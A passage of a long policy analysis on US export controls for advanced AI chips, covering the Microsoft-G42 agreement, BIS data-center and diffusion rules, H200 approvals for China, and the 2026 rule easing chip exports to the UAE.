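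Arbitration in London gave Microsoft a real advantage, because an Emirati court might be more reluctant than a London arbitrator to rule against G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 also had business outside the UAE, including an AI chip cluster in California that it ran with the American chipmaker Cerebras. Cutting off G42's Azure service might work faster than arbitration, since G42 was moving important systems there. The press reports don't mention a contractual right to do that, but a supplier in Microsoft's position has plenty of informal leverage.

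The companies have kept these penalties secret, so nobody outside the deal can apply the *p × L > G* test to them. That secrecy is itself a weakness. The maximum fine for breaking export law is public, so smugglers can see what they risk and members of Congress can judge whether it is too low.

### Microsoft as investor, supplier and enforcer

A harder problem is that Microsoft would have to want to punish G42. A large penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's own stake and might drive away a major Azure customer. Smith, who would presumably have a say in the decision, sits on G42's board. Microsoft (2025) also expected to have spent more than $4.6 billion on data centers in the UAE by the end of 2025, about three times what it paid for its stake. These buildings would stay under Emirati control during any dispute with Sheikh Tahnoon's company.

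On the other hand, Microsoft could survive losing G42. Its cloud business took in $38.9 billion in a single quarter of 2024, and the US government matters more to it than any one partner. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council, relied on this when asked how Washington would enforce such agreements. TechCentral quotes him as saying that enforcement would "vary by context" and might take diplomatic talks, or pressure from an American vendor that wants to keep working with the US government. His answer is plausible, but it makes the government's power over Microsoft the main reason to trust Microsoft as an enforcer, so a company with less to lose in Washington would be a weaker enforcer.

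Microsoft's own security was also in doubt. Shortly before the deal, a US review board sharply criticized the company over a breach in which Chinese hackers obtained senior officials' data. Microsoft's right to audit G42 is worth less if Microsoft can't reliably keep the same hackers out of its own systems.

Money is a poor remedy in any case. If G42 let a Chinese laboratory copy a model's weights, an arbitration award might compensate Microsoft, but the laboratory would still have the model. Nor would an award bring back a chip that had crossed the border or undo the training of a model. The harm to national security would fall on the public, which is not a party to the arbitration. Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt model weights while they were in use, and that promising solutions were at least a year away. Until then, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault," which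 would separate the sensitive chips and weights from the rest of a data center and restrict who could enter. This separation would probably do more good than the arbitration clause, because it could prevent the theft.

The contract also binds only Microsoft and G42. In the example above, Microsoft could pursue G42 but would have no claim under the agreement against the Chinese company behind the shell firm. Other Emirati companies aren't bound either, including e&, a state-owned telecom company that held 40% of Khazna, the G42 company building Microsoft's data centers. G42's promise to stop using Huawei did not apply to e&, and CSIS's researchers note that e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024, the month when G42 was publicizing its break with China. The memorandum concerned energy-efficient networks and covered data centers, though the researchers could not tell whether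 it would affect any data centers run by American companies.

### The case for conditional access

Supporters of the agreement reasonably argued that the UAE could buy the technology elsewhere. It was rich and determined to build AI data centers, and much of its telecom network already ran on Huawei equipment. If Washington had refused, Huawei might have supplied the data centers. The United States would then have had no say over who used them, and Chinese engineers would have maintained them.

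The alternative was to offer American technology with conditions attached. CSIS's researchers describe the UAE as a "swing state" in the competition between the United States and China. They say the Biden administration bet that such countries would accept burdensome rules in return for better technology. The United States could offer advanced chips, leading AI models and cloud services together, and China could not match that package at scale. Emirati officials told the researchers that the American lead was the main reason they were willing to separate from China in AI, and one said "decoupling is the right word" for what was happening in this part of the economy.

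Delay also risked helping Huawei. A Microsoft representative told the same researchers that Huawei was exploiting the slow American approvals "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials. Huawei was the top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair that autumn. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* that White House officials accepted this logic and favored the Microsoft deal because it offered an alternative to Huawei.

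Microsoft executives went further and argued that a country that builds on American cloud services will find it hard to leave, because switching would mean rebuilding software and the services become more useful as more companies adopt them. If this is right, a few years of conditional access could lead to a long period of influence. The researchers were skeptical because G42 was already the largest customer of Cerebras, had recently begun working with Qualcomm, and wanted its software to run on many kinds of chips. A company with that much money and engineering talent can probably switch if it wants to.

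The contract could also cover conduct that export law did not. In 2024 American companies could sell AI models to almost anyone abroad without government oversight, as Alper and Bing noted. Export rules also largely left out remote access. The contract barred Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train models, and it banned surveillance uses that export law might have allowed. These terms could take effect at once, while BIS was still considering rules. A contract is a sensible way for the owner of a valuable model to fill such gaps, because the owner can decide whether to supply the model at all.

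G42 seems to have put real security measures in place. It showed CSIS researchers documents listing more than 100 security and privacy controls that it had voluntarily adopted from a US government catalog. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors with looser rules. The researchers toured a data center and saw nothing that contradicted the companies' description of its security, though they couldn't fully verify it. The UAE government paid for the travel and accommodation of some members of their delegation, but not for the research or writing.

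All this is good evidence that conditional access can change a company's behavior, but weaker evidence that private contracts can do so on their own. G42 sold its Chinese stakes before the Microsoft deal, after BIS had threatened consequences and the Commerce Department had tightened controls on chips for the UAE. Washington had leverage because G42 could not get the chips without its permission. If Microsoft had been free to ship whatever it liked, G42 would have had less reason to scrap its Huawei equipment, and a rival American supplier might have asked for fewer concessions.

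The benefits also depended on how far the UAE would distance itself from China. Officials there told the researchers that the separation was limited to AI, and one called a complete break "anathema." In July 2024 the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang. Conditional access may have changed who supplied G42's servers without changing the loyalties of the state behind it, which would matter most in a crisis.

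### Objections in Congress, and Microsoft's replies

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had been criticizing the deal since May 2024. He complained that the administration had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing, and told Politico that he would use his powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to review every license connected with the deal. On July 10 he and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher on the China committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

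In their letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), the two chairmen accepted the aim of limiting Chinese influence in the Gulf but objected to an "unprecedented transfer" of sensitive technology with no clear regulations in place. They alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had ties to Chinese-linked organizations, some of which were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They also mentioned that the UAE's president had recently visited Beijing, where he had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

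McCaul and Moolenaar asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any technology, services or research went to G42. They also wanted a briefing on the safeguards before the second phase began, and argued that this phase would need much stronger safeguards than the first. The request was reasonable because the evidence they wanted was classified or scattered among agencies, so Microsoft could not have assembled it however conscientious it was. Supercomputer makers had the same difficulty judging Russian and Chinese buyers in the 1990s.

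Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the government and that national security would remain a "principal priority," according to Alper and Bing. A spokesman had earlier told Politico that the agreement was helping to bring G42 up to the highest American standards, and that later stages would include extensive protections agreed with the government. In 2025 Microsoft added that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement, and had changed it in response to their suggestions. This account and the letter's complaint about the lack of consultation may both be true, since the chairmen acknowledged "numerous productive conversations" with Microsoft and their main complaint was about the administration.

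Microsoft welcomed a debate on new laws and did not claim that its contract made government control unnecessary. Smith told Reuters he expected the process to end in rules or export controls that applied broadly, "not just to Microsoft and G42." Not all lawmakers opposed the deal. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the China committee, said he had "complete confidence" that the administration had examined it properly.

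### The export license

While Congress argued, the administration slowed its approval of large chip shipments to the Gulf. Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would fully separate from China. Officials and companies discussed other safeguards, such as adding a switch that could disable the chips remotely or running the whole operation from the United States. TechCentral reported in July 2024 that approval depended partly on how well Microsoft and G42 could protect the chips after delivery.

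In December, Axios reported that the US government had approved exports of advanced AI chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operated. One source dated the approval to September, five months after the companies announced their agreement. Semafor had reported in September that officials had approved Nvidia chips for G42 earlier that year. The two reports may describe separate licenses, or give different accounts of who would receive the chips under the same license. The recipient matters because Microsoft would control access to chips in its own facility, while access to chips sent to G42 would depend on G42's controls.

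According to Axios, the license had these conditions:

- Microsoft must keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries and from organizations on the Entity List. For China, this covers anyone physically in the country, the Chinese government, and anyone who works for an organization with its headquarters there.
- People under US Treasury sanctions may not enter.
- Nobody may use the facility or its chips to train AI models for people from arms-embargoed countries.

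The ban on training resembles G42's reported promise to Microsoft, but a breach has different consequences. If G42 broke the contract, Microsoft could decide whether to seek a penalty. The license made Microsoft itself answerable to the government for the facility's security, and if it broke a license condition, it would face the civil and criminal penalties of export law. G42's own documents also list a duty under the licenses to notify BIS of noncompliance, which no published term of the private agreement requires.

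The reported conditions prohibited training, but did not clearly prohibit a remote customer from running a model that someone else had already trained. CSIS's researchers learned that Microsoft intended its three new Emirati data centers mainly for running models. G42's own policy was possibly stricter than the license in one respect. Semafor reported that G42 barred Chinese nationals from working at its data centers, while the license's restrictions, as Axios described them, depended mainly on where people were and whom they worked for. This private safeguard added some protection, although G42 had adopted it while trying to win approval for chips.

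The government could also limit the number of chips, which the agreement is not known to have done. G42 planned for the three data centers to hold the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft's licenses under the Biden administration let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older and weaker chip, so they covered less than a quarter of the plan. Officials could watch how Microsoft handled the first shipments before approving more, which limited the damage if they had misjudged Microsoft or G42.

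The agreement probably helped Microsoft get the license, because it gave officials a partner that had discarded its Huawei equipment and an American company ready to supervise it. But it did not remove the need for a license, and Microsoft needed new ones for its next chips in 2025. Microsoft credits the approvals largely to its work to meet the licenses' own conditions. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not let G42 receive advanced chips without a license until July 2026.

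## Three US rules that made company safeguards a condition of export

Microsoft's contract with G42 is secret, and only those two companies can enforce it. Between October 2024 and January 2026, BIS published three rules that made similar safeguards, such as customer screening and secure buildings, conditions for receiving American chips. Probably no data center ever gained approval under the Data Center Validated End User program, and BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule on Nvidia H200-class chips led to approvals for almost 880,000 chips for China, so it offers the most evidence about how such conditions work.

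### Approving a data center in advance

In October 2024, BIS opened the Data Center Validated End User program, under which one approval of a site could replace a separate license for each sale. The program covered every country where advanced chips needed a license, except those under arms embargoes.

The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required the operator to list its current and potential customers in its application, unless a law prevented this, and to disclose any dealings with organizations on the Entity List or US sanctions lists. The operator also had to explain who could enter the building or log in to the machines, how much compute each type of use required, and how it kept prohibited suppliers' equipment out of its network. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the answers together.

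G42 had promised Microsoft several of the same things, but these departments could also check a customer list against secret intelligence.

Under the rule, the host country's government would also need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe use of the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security was less firm when it announced the program, writing that authorization "may include" such assurances. Even so, these assurances came closer to an intergovernmental agreement than the Microsoft-G42 contract that was called one.

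BIS could tailor the conditions to each site. It might, for instance, bar anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or limit how much compute the operator could provide to customers from countries of concern. Twice a year the operator had to report:

- its inventory of controlled equipment, with the date each item arrived and who received it;
- how it was using its compute;
- its current customers and what each used.

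Reports this infrequent can arrive too late to stop misuse. A customer who trained a model in January might not appear in a report until July 15, whereas guards under the security plans of the 1990s could read a supercomputer's logs every day. BIS could learn more between reports by asking for records or visiting the site, and the operator had to agree to such visits in advance. But visitors, like the supercomputer inspectors, would learn more about where the machines were than about what the machines had computed.

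If an operator broke the terms, BIS could suspend or revoke its status, and the usual penalties of export law also applied. Revocation was probably the more credible threat against a foreign company because it required no trial. It would cut off new chips to a business that needed them, but would not remove the chips already installed.

BIS expected only about ten applications. It promised to name each approved data center in the export regulations, so exporters would know where they could ship. The list published with the rule contained only companies approved under an older program for China and India. No data center is publicly known to have been approved, and Microsoft, an obvious candidate, still needed individual licenses for its Emirati data centers in 2025. The original program had little time to produce results, because BIS rewrote it less than four months after opening it.

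### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rewrite came in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which BIS issued a week before President Biden left office in January 2025. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, describes a license requirement for advanced chips that covered the whole world. How much it mattered depended on the country. Digital Policy Alert's *issued interim final rule on export controls* summarizes three tiers:

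| Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea | Exempt from the restrictions |
| About 120 others | A cap on the number of chips |
| Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | No access |

Orders of up to 1,700 GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip) needed no license. A White House fact sheet put the cap for most middle-tier countries at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs.

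A company could avoid the country cap by qualifying as a trusted operator. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice from the US Census Bureau to exporters, describes a "universal" authorization that covered all of an approved owner's data centers. Only companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries could apply. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in those countries and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies elsewhere could seek a "national" authorization for one country at a time.

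Both kinds of company had to meet security standards for their buildings, staff, suppliers and computer systems. These drew partly on FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so companies that wanted to store such weights abroad would need to protect them.

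The incentive was well designed. A company that spent money on security could build far more abroad than one that did not, and the limits on location would reduce the damage if its security failed. But BIS would have had a lot to check, because it had to track chip totals for about 120 countries and the worldwide holdings of each trusted operator.

Nvidia opposed the whole rule. On the day of its release, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers without making the United States safer. Microsoft objected mainly to the caps. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that they would push countries such as Poland, Switzerland and the UAE toward Chinese suppliers. He urged the Trump administration to drop the caps but keep the security requirements.

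Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, supported the rule in an April 2025 position paper. It asked the government to lower the number of chips buyers could obtain without a license, since smugglers could split a large order into small ones. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and higher limits for countries that had secure data centers and reached agreements with Washington.

These positions matched the companies' interests. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, Microsoft was already spending heavily on data center security, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers but sells no chips. Microsoft's proposal is the most relevant to whether company safeguards can replace export controls, because it would have relied on those safeguards without a limit on quantity. That would work if the safeguards were reliable, but a cap would be one of the few ways to limit the loss if they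 weren't.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had postponed three of the security paragraphs until January 2026. Two days before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody found out which view was right. BIS argued that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with countries in the middle tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

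The formal rescission came 18 months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also restricted remote access. Until then, the published regulations still contained duties that officials had been ordered not to enforce. A company that neglected those duties risked less than G42 would have by neglecting its contract with Microsoft, because Microsoft was entitled to complain.

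### H200 chips for China

The January 2026 rule instead opened the Chinese market, which had been almost closed. It applied to chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, that were already on sale in the United States and fell below set limits on processing power and memory speed. Exporters had to supply a list of certifications to get case-by-case review of a sale to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, so on paper Alibaba had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia.

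The better treatment applied only to chips shipped from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. An independent laboratory then had to confirm that each shipment contained the kind of chip described in the application. The laboratory could test a sample it chose itself. It had to be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS could disqualify it at any time for any reason.

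The volume cap limited the processing power exported to China, for each chip model, to 50% of what US customers had received since the model went on sale. If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could receive up to 500,000. This preserved an American lead in that chip, but the cap rose with each US sale and did not limit how much any one Chinese company could buy.

The exporter also had to certify several things about the buyer. No military or weapons-related user could receive the chips or have remote access to them. The buyer had to describe its physical security and customer screening. If it rented out the chips, it had to name its intended customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and promise not to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone BIS had not been told about.

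### What BIS can check inside China

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but it did not specify the methods. The table estimates how much the bureau could learn, based on where the evidence is.

| Certification | Where the evidence is | How well BIS can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is within the performance limits | A US laboratory | Well, before shipment |
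| China's total is within 50% of US sales | The exporter's sales records | Well |
| US customers will not wait longer for their orders | The exporter's order book and its plans with foundries | Partly, because BIS must judge what a foundry would otherwise have made |
| The buyer is not a military user | Company registries, intelligence and the buyer's offices | Partly, before shipment |
| The buyer keeps prohibited users off its machines | The buyer's account records in China | Poorly |
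| The buyer does not pass on model weights | The buyer's computers in China | Hardly at all |
| The data center is physically secure | The data center in China | Poorly, unless China permits a visit |

BIS can check the conditions that protect American customers and the American lead much better than those meant to prevent misuse. To check for misuse, it has to rely on the exporter, who relies on the Chinese buyer. A paper review can catch some bad buyers before shipment, but checks afterward require access, and China refused most inspections of American supercomputers in the late 1990s, when relations were arguably better.

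The rule sets no penalties of its own, so the general ones apply, including the civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale. Suppose a seller makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of chips and knowingly submits a false certification. By the *p × L > G* test, the maximum fine deters the seller only if the chance of detection is above 30%. A chance that high is plausible for a false sales total, which BIS can look up, but doubtful for a false statement about who uses a server in Shenzhen. If the buyer has deceived the seller as well, the main culprit is in China, and BIS can cut that company off from further American goods but can't arrest its managers.

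### Approvals and empty offices

On November 19, 2026, the public learned how BIS had applied the rule. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 from December 2025 through May 2026.

The figure 75,000 recurs in the tables. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. BIS apparently capped each supplier's sales to each buyer, so a large buyer could double its allowance by buying from both.

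According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the committee told reporters that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. It is hard to accept that the risk was low in all of them, because Nvidia's applications named two little-known companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, described as suspected "smuggling fronts".

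Earlier that month, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) of The New York Times looked for New Matrix in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing. They found an empty building with wires hanging where the lights should have been, according to 彭's (2026) summary on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it. The company was about 17 months old, and its owner had links to a Chinese investment fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. The Commerce Department had nevertheless approved New Matrix to assemble H200 chips into servers.

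The reporters found these warning signs by visiting an address and reading a company registry, and either Nvidia or BIS could have arranged the same checks before the chips were due to leave. An empty registered office does not prove smuggling, since a young company may work somewhere else. Two analysts speculated that New Matrix could be a front for the blacklisted fund's associates. Mast seemed unsure whether BIS had approved the two companies' part in the sales.

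Critics also objected to the better-known buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received 272,000 of the approvals, or about 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told reporters that this "calls into question" whether Commerce had conducted a serious security review. The Pentagon listed some of the companies only after BIS had approved their licenses, so his argument is weaker for those. The January rule also uses export law's definition of a military user, which is separate from the Pentagon's list, so exporters could certify a listed company as civilian without necessarily lying.

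Pressure from the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, may explain some of the approvals. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said he pushed staff to speed up H200 sales. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve a sale over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. If so, the departments that could have corrected an exporter's mistaken view of its customer had less influence than the process suggests. BIS said its decisions involved consultation among several agencies.

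The approval rate offers some support for the agency. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one in four of the chips requested. But exporters who expect cuts may ask for more than they need, and a reviewer can cut the quantity without examining the buyer closely.

### Few chips arrived

The approvals are a poor measure of deliveries. The tables, dated May 11, mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The following month, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that limited numbers were entering China under Chinese government permits.

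Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it withheld approval for large imports. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had each received around 10,000. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales had included all the stored chips, the price would have been at most $4,000 per chip, far below what an H200 costs. Most of the stored chips must therefore be counted in another period's sales or remain unsold.

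The chips in Hong Kong also show a gap in the January rule. Exporters had to describe security at the final buyer's site, but not at a warehouse where hundreds of thousands of chips might spend months on the way there.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. American conditions may have delayed some sales, but Chinese policy is the main reason so few of the chips are on the mainland. The low number should not be credited to customer screening or laboratory tests. The lack of known misuse does not show that the screening works either, because few chips have been there to misuse.

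### What a public rule adds to a contract, and what it costs

Anyone can read the certifications that Nvidia had to make, so the House committee and outside experts could compare them with the approvals and complain about particular buyers. Nobody outside the Microsoft-G42 deal can check that deal in the same way. But only the rules for these licenses are public by default. The approvals became public because the committee voted to release them under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that permits disclosure in the national interest. The committee called it the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history, which suggests that outsiders rarely see such records.

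A regulation also brings penalties that companies don't have to negotiate, but these have little effect if officials don't pursue violators. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported in December 2026 that Commerce Department investigators had turned to the FBI because, in one source's words, smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". If the insiders are right, a smuggler whom BIS has already caught may still escape punishment, so the chance of detection matters less than it should.

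A regulation gives competitors the same terms. The H200 rule sets technical limits that any chipmaker can meet, and AMD received approvals alongside Nvidia. Under private contracts, a customer could look for the supplier with the loosest conditions. But competitors may not have equal influence over a regulation's terms. The H200 policy changed after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

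Delay is the drawback companies mention most. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that review and licensing took more than half a year, a long time for a chip already a generation old. Some delay is useful for security because it gives other agencies time to object. It is harder to defend when nobody visits an assembler's office during the extra months.

BIS can change export controls fairly quickly. It does not have to seek public comment first, and the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. But the rules' requirements are rigid. Fixed technical limits go out of date as chips improve, and every H200 bound for China had to detour through the United States. By contrast, Microsoft and G42 could change their safeguards whenever both agreed.

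The amount of paperwork is hard to measure, partly because BIS's own estimates are hard to believe. BIS estimated that the H200 rule would bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application. An exporter could hardly collect a Chinese cloud company's customer list in that time, let alone check it.

Political change may be the largest risk for anyone who relies on a government rule. Two days before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline, any company that had begun upgrading its data centers to qualify under it lost its main regulatory reason to finish. A private contract can outlast a change of president if the companies still want to keep it.

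## The United Arab Emirates from 2025: from licenses to approved companies

In July 2026, the United States let G42 and its cloud business, Core42, buy advanced AI chips without a license. Eight American companies received the same permission for their operations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 had spent years building security systems to win licenses, and the new rule did not require it to keep those systems. Of the recent changes to export controls, this one came closest to replacing licenses with trust in particular companies.

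### The 2025 framework and the licenses that followed

In May 2025, just after BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump visited the Gulf, and the United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE promised matching investments in American data centers. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reported that the partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. But the administration did not disclose important terms, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that it might not have settled them.

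The chips were for the planned UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, according to G42's press release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, published by AAP. In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate the whole campus would need about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of purchases at the maximum. Losing track of 1% of them would leave 17,500 chips unaccounted for.

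Chip diversion from the UAE was already a concern. The Reuters story *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, published by KSL, cites a source who said organized smugglers had been moving AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud also operated in the UAE.

The framework did not end the license requirement, and American companies got their licenses first. In September 2025, Microsoft received permission to ship the UAE Nvidia GB300 chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, nearly three times what it had accumulated there under the Biden administration. Microsoft described the safeguards behind these licenses as "updated and stringent" but gave no details. In October, the U.S. government approved exports worth billions of dollars for other American companies, such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United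 States.

G42 was still waiting when a spokesperson argued in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) that the company's security systems could "provide verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse." Semafor pointed out that these systems already met industry standards, so G42 had few improvements left to offer. Officials apparently treated American ownership as a safeguard in itself.

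In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, far more computing power than Microsoft's September licenses covered. Humain, a Saudi company, received the same allowance. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," and BIS would monitor their compliance. The department did not publish the requirements, and the people who spoke to Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* declined to describe them.

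According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges. If so, the government was using the license to bargain for investment as well as security. Only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42 when the rules changed in July 2026.

### What G42 monitors, and who can see it

G42 runs controlled American chips inside what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls it developed under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. G42 says these include physical and electronic access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and measures that separate the controlled chips from its other systems. Semafor reports that the cooling equipment and security cameras are also on separate systems, so an attacker who breaks into a camera can't easily reach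 the servers.

In February 2026, G42 announced plans to add a "common operating picture" that would continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track how much compute its clusters use, down to the "token level," a term it does not explain. A token could be a digital credential or a small piece of text that a language model processes, and counting either would not show what a customer was building.

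Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He also said G42 was doing this voluntarily. G42's own announcement promised only "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which might mean a live data feed or an occasional meeting.

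The two governments discussed the system again on March 26. According to a State Department note quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the Regulated Technology Environment was already operating, but G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The evidence that G42 keeps logs is therefore stronger than the evidence that American officials can read them.

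G42's announcement does not name an outside auditor. By contrast, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia has a security consultant, Alvarez & Marsal, approved by the Commerce Department to oversee its American AI chips. The firm's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) presents both KAUST and G42 as models, and discloses that its authors also helped design G42's environment while at another firm. It proposes making outside consultants a standard part of large AI deployments, which would presumably bring Alvarez & Marsal business.

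Even this sympathetic paper states that verifying what customers do with chips "remains only partially solved." An operator can inspect customers' inputs and outputs, but this conflicts with confidentiality and data protection laws. It can also infer the use from patterns of activity, which is less intrusive but less certain. Either way, an approved customer may be serving someone else whom the operator never sees. G42 might see from its logs that a Dubai software company used 1,000 chips for a month, but not that the resulting model belonged to a firm in Shanghai.

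### The rule of July 10, 2026

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule, moves the country into a group of close partners that can receive many sensitive goods more easily. It still requires a license for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempts listed recipients. The rule took effect on July 10, 2026, and was published in the Federal Register on July 14.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
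|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license |
| G42 and Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | License, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies | License, unless BIS adds them to the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The purchaser and any intermediaries don't have to be, so a distributor that BIS has never examined may handle the chips on their way to G42.

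Including the armed forces is bold, since the Emirati air force trained with China's in 2024. The government's exemption does not cover state-owned companies, so the telecom company e&, which signed the 2024 memorandum with Huawei, would have to apply if it wanted chips without a license.

A company that applies should get an answer within 30 days. The secretary of commerce decides, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped review applications for validated data centers, have no stated role.

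BIS promises to weigh an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record," but only where it discusses License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a separate permission that covers military items and other sensitive goods. Applicants for AI chips use the same procedure, so BIS will probably consider the same things, but it has not published a standard they must meet.

Exports to approved companies are still subject to restrictions on end uses and end users. An exporter that knows G42 will pass the chips to a company on the Entity List, for example, still needs a license. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking end uses and restricted parties and to keep records. But many of these restrictions depend on what the exporter knows, and the rule gives exporters no new way to learn who uses the chips or for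 what.

The rule omits most of the security duties from earlier arrangements. Approved companies don't have to report their inventory or customers, meet a standard for their buildings, screen remote users or protect model weights. Unlike validated data centers, they don't have to agree to inspections in advance. The rule also sets no limit on the number of chips and does not mention G42's Regulated Technology Environment.

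The eight American companies can receive thermal imaging cameras for their Emirati data centers under License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which has its own conditions and record-keeping duties. Oddly, the AI chips that those cameras guard need neither a license nor a license exception, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains.

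BIS estimates that the whole rule, which also covers items such as satellites, will result in 50 fewer license applications a year, saving 25 hours and $950. These figures include the time spent filing forms, but not the months of negotiation over security that came with G42's licenses.

### Security duties outside the rule

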